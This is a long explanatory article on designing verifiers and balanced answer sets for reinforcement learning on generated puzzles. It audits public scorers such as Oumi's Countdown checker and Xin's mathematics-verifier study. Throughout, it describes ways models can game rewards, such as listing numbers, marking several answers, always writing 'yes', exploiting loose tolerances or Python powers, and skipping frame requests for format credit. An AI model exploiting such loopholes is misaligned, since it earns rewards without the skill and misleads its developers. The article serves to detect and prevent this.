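Writing a program twice used to be expensive. Knight and Leveson's programmers spent an average of about 48 hours each reading the specification, designing and debugging. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the traditional cost of N versions at about N times the cost of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Most puzzle solvers are also simpler than the radar program. People now probably spend more time working out which of two programs is wrong than writing the second one.

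External solvers also need maintenance. A new version of SymPy might evaluate an integral that the old one returned unevaluated, so the same seed could produce a different reference answer. Sileo and colleagues pin every dependency's version and distribute the solvers in Docker images.

A developer can find a common bug by running the second solver on a random sample of instances. If a fault affects 1% of instances and the second solver handles those correctly, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. If the fault affects 0.1% of instances, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000. The sample should cover all the difficulty settings, and instances on which the second solver times out should count as unchecked.

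## Answer formats, extraction and comparison

A correct reference answer is of little use if the verifier can't recognise the same answer in a model's response, which may also contain working, other numbers and a closing remark. A typical verifier works in four steps. It extracts the part that holds the answer, normalises it by removing differences that don't matter, parses it into a number or another object, and compares the result with the reference or the rules of the puzzle. An error at any step can make the verifier accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

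| Step | Example of leniency | Example of strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Takes a number from the working | Misses an answer that isn't on the last line |
| Normalise | Deletes a minus sign with the punctuation | Rejects `18.` when the reference is `18` |
| Parse | Allows powers in Countdown | Crashes on an unreduced fraction |
| Compare | Accepts 10,001 for 10,000 | Rejects 2/4 for 1/2 |

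### Finding the answer

The usage example from Stojanovski and colleagues passes the model's response and the stored instance directly to the task's scoring function. If the response includes the model's working, the developer must either extract the answer first or use a scorer that searches the whole response.

Searching the response for the reference answer is very lenient. In the detector task `acre`, "My conclusion is off" contains the letters `on`, so a plain text search would accept it when the right answer is on. A model could also pass by listing all three possible answers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k*, a scorer for the school word problems in the GSM8K collection, at least records a right answer separately from a response that merely contains it.

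Even a small amount of partial credit for containing the answer can do harm. Suppose a scorer gives a response credit equal to the fraction of its characters that the reference answer makes up. If the reference is `4`, the response `1 2 3 4` scores only 1/7. But if the other seven responses in the group score zero, GRPO gives this one the same advantage as if it had received full credit, so the model learns to list numbers.

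Other verifiers look for the answer in a fixed place. Oumi's GSM8K scorer has a strict mode, which requires a marker before the answer, and a flexible mode, which takes the last number in the response. The flexible mode would extract 7 from "She spends 3 dollars on each of the 7 days", even if the question asked for the daily cost. Its pattern also treats full stops as part of a number, so it extracts `18.` from "The answer is 18.", which would fail a text comparison with `18`.

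A fallback that extracts a number when the final answer is missing can hide the fact that a response was cut off. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that used up its 512-token limit before reaching its final answer. The extractor took a number from the unfinished working instead, which made the model look broken. With longer responses and no fallback, the model scored 90.5%.

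NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, recommends reading the last marked answer so that the verifier doesn't score part of the working. Its example for LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command finds the last box and returns nothing if that box is never closed. However, the guide's multiple-choice example returns the first match, so it would extract B from a response that contained "A tempting answer: B" and ended with "Answer: C".

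Accepting any of several marked answers would be worse than counting only the last one. In a two-islander knights-and-knaves puzzle, a model could mark all four possible answers and always score. If only the last one counts, marking all four has no advantage over marking one.

### Normalising for the task

Ignoring differences in case, spacing or punctuation prevents many false negatives, but a difference that is harmless in one task can change the answer in another. NVIDIA's example code for questions with short text answers converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so "The Eiffel Tower" matches "eiffel tower". Applied to numbers, the same code would turn −5 into 5 and 1.5 into 15. In a puzzle about islanders called A and B, it would delete the answer `A`, so the answer `the` would match it.

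In a milder case from Reasoning Gym, Sileo and colleagues report that `letter_jumble` strips punctuation that should be preserved according to its prompt. Their own task on equivalent tables normalises more carefully. It ignores row and column order but counts duplicate rows, because two identical rows don't mean the same as one.

The prompt and the stored answer also need to agree on the form. Three Reasoning Gym tasks show how they can diverge:

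- The example of `shortest_path` that Stojanovski and colleagues print first requests a sequence of directions, but ends by asking for the length of the path. The stored answer is `up right right`, so a model that answers 3 has followed the last instruction and still doesn't match.
- Their `knights_knaves` example gives a sentence without a full stop as the required format, but the stored answer has one. A literal comparison would reject a correct answer in exactly the requested form.
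- According to Sileo and colleagues, `power_function` requests scientific notation but stores an ordinary decimal number.

A scorer can allow for these differences, but it then accepts a form that the prompt doesn't describe. The answer contract, which states the answer forms a verifier must accept, should therefore appear in the prompt as well as in the verifier's documentation.

### A public Countdown checker

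Oumi's Countdown function correctly rejects a bare copy of the target, but it has other weaknesses. It works like this:

1. It keeps only the last line of the response and takes the text between the last pair of answer tags on that line.
2. It collects every run of digits in this text and checks that they match the supplied numbers.
3. It allows only digits, brackets, spaces, decimal points and the symbols `+`, `-`, `*` and `/`, then runs the text as Python code.
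4. It gives full marks if the result is within 0.00001 of the target.

The table shows what this code does with five answers.

| Numbers | Target | Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 24 | `2*3*4` | accepted | correct |
| 2, 3, 4 | 24 | `2*3*4`, with a line break after the closing tag | rejected | the last line is empty |
| 2, 3, 4 | 24 | `2*3*4 = 24` | rejected | 24 is not a supplied number |
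| 2, 3, 4 | 32 | `2**3*4` | accepted | `**` means "to the power of" in Python |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | `1.5*4` | accepted | the digit check reads 1.5 as 1 and 5 |

The third answer is reasonable because Oumi's prompt asks for "an equation". The last two are false positives if the game allows only the four basic arithmetic operations, which can't reach either target. A generator that checks solvability would not issue these two instances. But on solvable instances, powers and decimal points would still give the model extra ways to reach the target.

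The decimal-point error occurs because the function reads the numbers in two ways. The digit check finds 1, 5 and 4, while Python calculates with 1.5 and 4. The list of allowed characters has a similar weakness, because allowing `*` for multiplication also allows `**`.

Powers can also stall the verifier. If the supplied numbers are 50, 75 and 99, the answer `99**75**50` passes both checks, and Python then tries to calculate a number too large for any computer's memory. The function has no time limit. NVIDIA advises against running a model's answer as code and recommends a restricted parser.

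The small tolerance does no harm in ordinary three-number games. When the four basic operations combine three whole numbers from 1 to 100, the result is a fraction whose denominator is at most 10,000. A result that isn't a whole number therefore differs from a whole-number target by at least 0.0001, ten times the tolerance. Python can calculate with exact fractions, which makes the tolerance unnecessary for games of any size.

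### Xin's audit of four verifiers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested how often common mathematics verifiers reject correct answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from collections of mathematics problems, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning. For example, adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half, doesn't change its meaning. If a verifier compares the rewrite with the original and rejects it, the rejection must be a false negative, so nobody has to judge whether it was correct.

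Xin also made changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number. Accepting one of these is a false positive. Xin used 43 kinds of change in all, and the four verifiers returned 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the verifiers were configurations of the math-verify library, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. A third, from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares them as text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then symbolic algebra in SymPy.

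Xin wrote an answer contract for each verifier and counted the rejection of an answer as an error only if the contract included the answer's form. Xin put forms on which reasonable contracts differ, such as boxed answers and units, in a separate category. Xin also measured coverage, the share of inputs on which a verifier returns a verdict instead of crashing, timing out or failing to parse. Without this measure, a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have a false positive rate of zero.

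The first three columns of figures below are Xin's. The last is a recalculation from Xin's counts that includes the forms outside each contract.

| Verifier | Rewrites in its contract | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
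| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The contracts cover different kinds of rewrites, although Xin presents the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs. The text comparison rejected every rewrite of a set and every unreduced fraction, and its contract excludes both. With these included, it accepted about as many rewrites as the cascade. A developer choosing a verifier therefore needs to know how many kinds of rewrites its contract covers and how reliably the verifier follows that contract.

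Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures within its contract and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a line break followed it. According to earlier documentation, one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers because LaTeX is difficult to parse. Xin's result suggests that simply handling whitespace and punctuation could fix much of the problem.

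However, these shares partly reflect the choice of tests. About half of the 31,266 rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the set rewrites, but set rewrites caused only 3.8% of its failures because there were 634 of them. In a task whose answers are all sets, set rewrites would be the main problem.

Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, so the gap narrowed from about 41 points to 31. Xin writes that the order of the verifiers stayed the same, but the cascade moved narrowly ahead of the text comparison.

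Measuring coverage shows that the cascade needs a different repair from the other three. It accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but crashed or hit a parsing error on the rest, including every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. The others always returned a verdict but sometimes rejected a correct answer.

The differences were even larger outside the contracts, where the LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain-expression configuration 8.0% and the text comparison none. The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the verifier's name, version and settings, which Xin recommends reporting.

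The audit involved no training, and models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so the percentages aren't error rates for real outputs. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that rejecting a particular format mostly delays learning, because a model can learn to leave out the full stop. In a comparison of two models that weren't trained on the verifier, neither has had a chance to adapt, so the one that ends its answers with a full stop can look weaker.

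### When a tolerance accepts the wrong number

The same audit found false positives that depend on the size of the correct answer. Xin gave the verifiers answers that were wrong by exactly 1. Three verifiers rejected all of them. The cascade rejected every one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate on this test, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

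The cause is the relative tolerance of 0.0001. If the reference answer is g and the relative tolerance is ε, the verifier accepts any answer x for which

|x − g| ≤ ε|g|

An answer that is wrong by 1 therefore passes once |g| reaches 1/ε, which is 10,000 here. A smaller tolerance only raises the threshold. The numerical example from NVIDIA uses a relative tolerance of 0.000001, so it accepts 1,000,001 for 1,000,000. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems, allows 1%, so wrong whole numbers start to pass when the correct answer is about 100.

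A tolerance of 1% can make sense for a physical quantity, since two people may round constants differently, but not for a count or a product. Reasoning Gym's `products` task can ask for the product of two five-digit numbers, which may be close to 10 billion. With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, an answer could be wrong by nearly a million and still pass. A model could exploit this on every large instance by working out the leading digits and inventing the rest.

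An absolute tolerance fails when the right answer is very small. NVIDIA's example also accepts any difference of up to 0.000001, so it accepts 0 when the right answer is 0.0000005. The guide itself advises choosing tolerances based on the task's units and precision instead of using one constant for every task.

Many generated tasks need no tolerance. Whole numbers can be compared exactly, and so can fractions once they are in lowest terms. Sums of decimals are also exact if the program uses decimal arithmetic. Standard floating-point numbers store most decimals as binary approximations, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 in Python. If the prompt specifies rounding to three decimal places, the verifier can round the exact reference the same way and check that the answer matches it exactly.

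### Format requirements and format rewards

A format requirement gives no credit for an answer in the wrong form, while a format reward gives credit for the right form even if the answer is wrong. The GSM8K example in *Implment Reward Function for Dataset*, from the documentation for the training library verl, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Oumi's Countdown function has an optional format score, set to 0 by default. If a user raises it, the function gives that score for any pair of answer tags, even an empty one.

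A format reward gives the model something to learn before it can solve any instances, but it also makes training curves harder to interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the sharp early rise in their training rewards partly to better formatting and partly to better problem-solving, but they don't measure how much each contributed. The format bonus itself can't have added more than 0.2 to the reward, and they exclude it from their evaluation tables.

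Learning the format can also raise the accuracy score. Suppose a model solves half of its instances but marks its answer properly in only 40% of its responses, whether or not the answer is right. The verifier then measures 20% accuracy. If the model learns to mark every answer, its measured accuracy rises to 50%, although it has learned no arithmetic. Developers can check for this by testing the untrained model in a setup where it can produce the required format. *What Broke & Why* did this for the model that scored 90.5%. The untrained version scored 89.5% with the same script, a difference the guide treats as noise.

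A small format bonus is fairly safe when some responses are correct. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes for a group of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and two bonus sizes.

| Response | Copies | Advantage with a bonus of 0.2 | Advantage with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | +1.71 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, right format | 4 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 2 | −0.85 | −1.41 |

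With the larger bonus, training no longer discourages a wrong answer in the right format. If none of the eight responses is correct, the advantages depend only on formatting, as they do when every answer passes in `game_of_life_halting`, and a tiny bonus has the same effect as a large one. The model therefore learns only formatting on tasks it can't yet solve.

*What Broke &amp; Why* describes a common complaint among developers that the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a model answered questions about long videos and could request extra frames before answering. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to stop requesting frames, because an immediate guess reliably earned the format reward and a badly written request risked earning nothing. The researchers removed the format reward but still ended the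 attempt after an invalid request, so correct formatting remained a requirement.

A reward for format alone could therefore reduce accuracy. It is the same for right and wrong answers, so it does nothing to preserve the model's existing skill. If short guesses fit the format more reliably than careful working does, training will favour the guesses. The risk is smaller when the format is compatible with the working, as it was with the trigger word "Certainly" in the decimal-sum experiments.

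Bonuses for features that usually accompany good work are risky for the same reason. The reward in *Physics-R1* adds 0.1 for a non-empty boxed answer, 0.15 if the response contains units and SymPy recognises all of them, and 0.2 for any fraction with a readable numerator and denominator, with the total capped at 1. A correct answer already gets the maximum without units or fractions, so these two bonuses mainly benefit wrong answers. A wrong answer can score 0.45 with a box, a unit and an irrelevant fraction, unless a separate check that applies to some problems deducts points.

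Credit for part of a solution is more closely tied to the task, but a model can still earn it by padding its answer. Suppose two of ten hidden Minesweeper cells are mines and a model lists all ten. A score based only on the share of mines found would be 100%. The F1 score, which also accounts for the share of listed cells that are mines, would be 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or about 33%. An exact comparison would give 0. Deveci and colleagues compare tasks only by complete success and report partial credit separately, so readers can see when a model gains partial credit without solving more instances.

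Format rewards may also be unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes evidence that models rewarded only for accuracy can learn the format quickly if the prompt explains it well.

### A stricter design

These failures suggest a simple design for most puzzle tasks. The prompt asks for one marked answer and describes its form. The verifier reads the last marked answer anywhere in the response, removes surrounding whitespace, and parses the answer with a small grammar written for the task. If it finds no marked answer, it doesn't search the working for one.

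For Countdown, the grammar needs only three rules:

- An expression is one or more terms joined by `+` or `-`.
- A term is one or more factors joined by `*` or `/`.
- A factor is a whole number or an expression in brackets.

This grammar rejects `2**3*4`, because a second `*` can't begin a factor, and it rejects `1.5*4` because 1.5 isn't a whole number. The program should then use the same parsed expression to check the answer's numbers against the supplied ones and to calculate the result, so that both steps work from the same numbers. It can calculate with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance. The developer must still decide whether to allow `2*3*4 = 24` or the symbol `×`, and either choice is fine if the prompt specifies it.

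The verifier should record why each response failed. NVIDIA recommends returning the extracted answer and whether extraction succeeded along with the reward. A fuller record could use these categories:

| Outcome | Reward | What a rise in its frequency may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | The model has improved or has found a loophole |
| Wrong value or wrong numbers | 0 | The instances have become harder |
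| No marked answer | 0 | The prompt is unclear or the length limit is too low |
| Outside the grammar | 0 | The contract excludes a reasonable form |
| Crash or timeout | 0, or excluded from the group | The verifier has a bug |

Coverage is the share of responses in the first two rows. A person or a slower model can review a sample of the remaining responses for correct answers, but the training reward does not have to accept every form of answer they find.

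Tests should focus on answers close to the boundary between right and wrong. NVIDIA's list includes a valid alternative form, a near miss, several marked answers, an empty response and an extreme number. Harmless rewrites like Xin's are easy to add. For Countdown, the line break, `2**3*4` and `1.5*4` would make good permanent tests.

The main drawback comes early in training, when a model may rarely produce the required form. If only one response in 100 contains a marked answer, about 92% of groups of eight contain none, and the model learns nothing from them even if it is good at arithmetic. The easiest remedy is a worked example in the prompt. If that isn't enough, a developer can give a small format reward during the first part of training and remove it once most responses contain a parseable answer.

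## Balanced answers and tests with simple baseline solvers

A verifier can judge every answer correctly and still reward a model that ignores the question. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of a task's yes-or-no questions, a model that always writes "yes" earns an average reward of 0.7. The checks described so far would not detect this problem, because the reference answers are right and the format is clear.

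### The guessing score

The guessing score of a task is the best expected reward of an answer chosen without reading the instance. If R(a, x) is the reward for answer a on instance x, the guessing score is

g = max over a of E[R(a, x)]

where E is the average over the instances the generator produces. In the example above, g is 0.7. Tossing a coin would earn only 0.5, so a developer who treats 50% as chance level would mistake the habit of writing "yes" for skill.

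The calculation should use the same reward as training, including any partial credit. ArgGYM's `status_query` task asks whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided, and all three statuses occur in every instance. A solver that gives every claim the same status therefore never solves a whole instance, but it would earn about a third of the partial credit if the statuses were equally common. Deveci and colleagues report that, with thinking mode off, Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma model they tested, earned 47.6 out of 100 in partial credit but solved only 1.7% of the instances completely.

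Guessing can also score well on tasks with numerical answers. If the shortest route through every maze takes five, six, seven or eight moves, a solver that always answers with the most common length will be right at least a quarter of the time.

The guessing score also helps with interpreting results. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so

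k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If guessing "yes" is right 70% of the time (g = 0.7), a model that knows 20% of the answers and writes "yes" to everything else would score 76%.

### How training settles on the common answer

Suppose a model ignores the question and writes "yes" with probability p. When the right answer is yes, each "yes" earns 1 more than each "no", and GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(p(1 − p)). When the right answer is no, the difference has the same size but the opposite sign. Averaged over the whole task, the advantage of "yes" over "no" is

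(0.7 − 0.3) / σ = 0.4 / σ

This is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so training keeps making "yes" more likely. At p = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight contain only "yes". All rewards in such a group are equal, so learning stops once every output is "yes", with the average reward at 0.7.

If more than 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that gets 60% of the questions right by reasoning earns less than it would by always writing "yes". With equal numbers of yes and no questions, always writing "yes" earns 0.5, so reasoning earns more. Balancing doesn't help a model that already gives the same answer every time, however, because its rewards within each group are equal whatever the mix of questions.

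Discarding uninformative groups doesn't help such a model either. In *TRON*, a collection of 520 visual reasoning tasks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop groups in which the outputs are all right or all wrong, but still count them towards the accuracy that decides when a task becomes harder. With the 70% threshold from Reasoning Gym's curriculum experiment, a model that always wrote "yes" in the example would therefore qualify for harder instances on roughly half of its checks.

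Developers can spot the problem by logging accuracy separately for each correct answer. A model that always answers yes scores 100% on yes questions and 0% on no questions, but developers can't see this from its overall accuracy of 70%.

### Two ways to balance answers

The first method is to choose the answer and then build an instance that has it. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) does this for several questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams of a system in which tokens move between places. Two of these questions are whether the system can reach a deadlock, a state in which no further move is possible, and whether the number of tokens stays within a limit. For the second question, the generator starts either from a structure that preserves a weighted total of the tokens or from one that lets them multiply forever. It then adds paths and cycles that leave the answer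 unchanged. A separate solver or a counterexample confirms the answer for each finished net.

A generator that builds yes and no instances differently can leave clues to the answer in the prompt. For example, if it always added the deadlock-causing part last, that part might always have the highest number. Koussios and colleagues therefore shuffle the names of places and transitions before writing out the net.

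The second method, stratified rejection, is to draw instances as usual, compute their answers and keep only as many of each answer as a quota allows. If answer a naturally has share s_a and the developer wants share t_a, the number of draws per accepted instance is

max over a of t_a / s_a

Balancing a 70–30 split by discarding surplus instances takes about 1.7 draws per instance kept (0.5/0.3). If only 5% of the answers are no, it takes ten. This method needs no special construction, but the rarer answer may occur mainly in unusual instances, in which case balancing the answers also makes the other features of those instances more common.

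Quotas within a single instance can create a new clue. If a prompt asked about six claims and always had exactly two of each of the three statuses, a model could work out the sixth from the other five, and there would be 90 possible answers instead of 729. ArgGYM loosely limits the imbalance between statuses, which reveals less than exact quotas would.

### Balance within levels and templates

A task can have equal numbers of yes and no answers overall and still be easy to guess. Suppose half of its instances are small grids and half are large, and the answer is yes for 80% of the small grids and no for 80% of the large ones. Half of all the answers are yes, but a model that answers "yes" for small grids and "no" for large ones scores 80%.

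To measure this, let z be a feature that is easy to read from the prompt, such as its difficulty level or wording. The best score from z alone is

g(z) = Σ P(z) × max over a of E[R(a, x) | z]

where the sum runs over the values of z. In this example the ordinary guessing score is 0.5 and g(z) is 0.8. Templates can have the same effect. For example, "Is it possible to …" might usually come with a yes and "Must it be true that …" with a no.

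The remedy is to balance the answers separately for each combination of level and template. In PetriBench, each of the three difficulty levels has 200 deadlock questions and 200 token-limit questions, and each group of 200 has equal numbers of positive and negative answers. The balance check should come after every filter, because a test for a unique solution can change the mix of answers, as it did with the two-islander puzzles.

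### Cues in generated logic problems

Level and template are only two of the features that can predict an answer. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) argues that logic problems contain so many such features that nobody can remove them all. Each problem in the paper gives facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and the solver must decide whether a further statement follows.

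The problems were generated in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The answer-first method labels each statement true or false and then draws facts and rules that fit those labels.

Both methods left a simple cue to the answer, the number of rules. In the rule-first set, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules, but for 92.7% of those with 80. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. A model can use this cue by counting the rules, without reading the statement it is asked about.

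Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on problems from each method. They had 560,000 problems per method, including those held out for testing. The table shows BERT's accuracy on problems that need six steps of reasoning.

| Training problems | Rule-first test | Answer-first test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

The rules of logic were the same in both sets, so a model that had learned to apply them should have done well on both. BERT was also large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand to solve every problem of up to ten steps. A model trained on both sets together still solved only 55.2% of the six-step problems in a slightly altered version of the answer-first set.

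They then removed the rule-count cue from the rule-first set by keeping equal numbers of true and false problems for each number of rules up to 80, while preserving the original mix of problem sizes. Training on this balanced set raised accuracy on six-step answer-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model trained on the original set scored only 88.3% on the balanced one, which shows that it had relied partly on the number of rules.

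Removing several cues together takes many more draws. Suppose a share P of the problems with some combination of features are true, where P is above one half. Making half of these problems true and half false, while keeping the combination as common as before, takes at least 0.5/(1 − P) times as many draws. The table gives three cases from the rule-first set.

| Features | True answers | Draws needed, at least |
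|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 statements per fact or rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, because other combinations may be even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding and removing all such cues is infeasible. Their figures are strong evidence against removing cues by discarding problems, but they don't rule out building better problems.

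A generator can remove many cues at once by making matched pairs of problems. Suppose the only fact is A, the rules are "if A, B" and "if B, C", and the question is whether C follows. The answer is yes. Replacing the second rule with "if D, C" changes the answer to no but keeps the number of facts, the number of rules and the length of each rule the same, so a solver that uses only these counts can't tell the two problems apart. A solver could still notice that D is neither a fact nor the conclusion of a rule, but checking that is part of the reasoning the task is meant to teach.

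BERT also had to answer in a single pass. Current models can write out their deductions, which gives them a better alternative to statistical cues. But an RLVR reward for the final answer is the same whether the model deduced the answer or guessed it correctly from the rule count, so the cues still matter.

### An audit by baseline solvers

Nobody can list every cue, so developers can use baseline solvers, which are programs that clearly don't reason as intended, to test whether such programs can score well. Each solver should answer a fresh sample of instances, and the real verifier should score the answers.

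| Baseline solver | What a high score reveals | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: gives the same answer every time | Some answers are too common, or doing nothing earns credit | Balance the answers or change the partial credit |
| Random: picks any well-formed answer | There are few possible answers or many correct ones | Use larger instances or ask for more of the solution |
| Greedy: takes the best-looking next step and never goes back | The task rarely needs planning | Add instances in which that step leads to failure |
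| Partial input: sees only part of the instance | That part gives away the answer | Rebuild the clues or the wrong options |
| Surface classifier: uses counts, lengths and words | Superficial features predict the answer | Balance those features or build matched pairs |
| Small model without reasoning: answers immediately | The task is easy, familiar or open to a shortcut | Inspect its successes and compare it with the same model when it reasons |

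In their checklist, Sileo and colleagues call for similar tests, with baselines that always give the most common answer or use only the prompt's words, length or formatting. If any baseline does substantially better than chance, they recommend diversifying the answers, removing the cue or discarding that version of the task.

The constant solver should try extreme answers as well as common ones. In a Minesweeper task with partial credit, it might list every hidden cell. In ArgGYM's construction tasks, it might leave the set of arguments unchanged. Deveci and colleagues keep this from earning points by giving no partial credit for a goal that was already met. In another of their tasks, the model must identify which claims change status after an update. They include claims that don't change, so listing every claim lowers the model's score.

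A random solver can do surprisingly well on small instances. Countdown with three numbers allows six orders, 16 pairs of operations and two ways to place brackets, giving 192 expressions. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4 and the target is 24, twelve of these expressions are correct, so a random one succeeds one time in 16. About 40% of groups of eight random attempts would contain at least one success. Early rewards on such instances are therefore weak evidence of arithmetic skill, and using more numbers would make them stronger evidence.

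The greedy solver tests whether a task needs search. Suppose the task is to make a sum with as few coins as possible. With coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits always gives the best answer. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and a target of 6, the same method gives 4 + 1 + 1, but 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A generator that used only the first set would never test planning. But a generator shouldn't keep only instances where the greedy method fails, because a model could then learn to avoid the greedy answer without looking for the best one.

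A surface classifier is usually a simple statistical model, trained on several thousand instances and tested on others. For the logic problems, its inputs would include the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a test sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a score of 51% could easily be chance, but 60% is unlikely to be. The score should be compared with the guessing score for the same level and template.

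A small model's success is harder to interpret because the task may simply be easy, or the model may have seen the instances before. Sileo and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters to give short answers, mixing one Reasoning Gym task at a time into its other training data. After 300 updates, it scored at least 0.90 on six of the 95 tasks, including `graph_color` and `propositional_logic`, but it scored no more than 0.05 on 45. They suggest that a near-perfect score may reflect mastery of a narrow set of outputs. Tasks with intermediate final scores seemed to improve performance on other reasoning tests more than tasks with near-perfect scores did, although the difference was not quite statistically clear.

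Testing one model with and without reasoning gives a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 0.90 on 18 Reasoning Core tasks when it reasoned at length, but averaged 0.61 on those tasks when it answered immediately. Reasoning helped a lot on average, but a developer would still want to inspect any task where the two scores were close.

### RAVEN and the answer choices

The best-known failure of this kind involved RAVEN, a large set of generated visual puzzles released in 2019. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The shapes, sizes, colours and numbers of objects follow rules along the rows. The solver must choose the missing picture from eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

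In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained models that saw the eight options but none of the grid. These models had no way to find the rules, yet one chose the right picture about 94% of the time.

The fault arose because the generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right picture. Suppose the right picture is a small dark triangle, and three of the seven wrong options change its shape, two its size and two its colour. Five of the eight options are then triangles, six are small and six are dark, so choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer.

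A solver could find the shortcut only by comparing the options. Each option was plausible on its own, and the position of the right answer in the list didn't matter, so checking that each of the eight positions was correct equally often would have missed the problem.

Hu and colleagues repaired the options in a new version called I-RAVEN, short for Impartial-RAVEN. Their method works in three rounds:

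1. Start with the right picture. Keep it and make a copy with one attribute changed, which gives two options.
2. Choose a second attribute. Keep both options and make a copy of each with that attribute changed, which gives four.
3. Do the same with a third attribute, which gives eight.

If the three attributes are shape, size and colour, the eight options might be every combination of triangle or square, small or large, and dark or light. Four are triangles and four are squares, and the other attributes split the same way, so the most common values no longer identify any one option.

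The table shows approximate accuracy before and after the repair. ResNet is a general image-recognition network. CoPINet was designed for these puzzles and compares the options with one another.

| Model | What it saw | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Options only | 72% | 12% |
| CoPINet | Options only | 94% | 14% |
| CoPINet | Grid and options | 91% | 46% |

On I-RAVEN, both models that saw only the options fell to around chance level. CoPINet's accuracy with the full puzzle also halved, and on RAVEN it had done slightly better without the grid than with it. Much of its earlier success had therefore probably come from the options.

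The new options are also easier to narrow down. Working out the right shape eliminates three options in the original example but four in I-RAVEN, so a solver that actually finds the rules gets more help from each one. Harder wrong answers are therefore unlikely to explain the drop in CoPINet's accuracy.

RAVEN was a test for image models, but a generator of text puzzles can make the same mistake whenever it creates wrong options by editing the right one. The partial-input test is easy to run in either case. A developer removes the puzzle and trains a model on the options alone. Training matters because an untrained model may miss the pattern.

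### Baselines in recent task suites

PetriBench publishes a guessing baseline of about 25% alongside its results. This is the average over four equally weighted categories, (50 + 50 + 0 + 0)/4. Two categories have balanced yes-or-no answers, and the other two require exact whole numbers, which Koussios and colleagues treat as almost impossible to guess.

Given this baseline, the overall hard-level scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 (25.5%) and Mistral Large 3 (23.8%) are not evidence of skill. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 39.1% on the easy level to 21.3% on the hard level. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77.8% on the hard level, far more than guessing could explain.

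Koussios and colleagues also tested whether simple surface statistics could separate the positive and negative answers, and report that these statistics could not do so reliably. This is useful evidence about the features they tried, but weaker evidence about combinations of features, which were the strongest cues in the logic problems.

The TRON audit measures the variety of answers and a small model's accuracy at different difficulty levels. Yang and colleagues sampled four instances of every task at each of four levels. One of their measures is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally common but can stay high when they are skewed. A 70–30 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, even though always giving the more common answer scores 70%. Four instances are also too few to detect such a split, because all four answers would match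 about 25% of the time with a 70–30 split and 12.5% with an even one.

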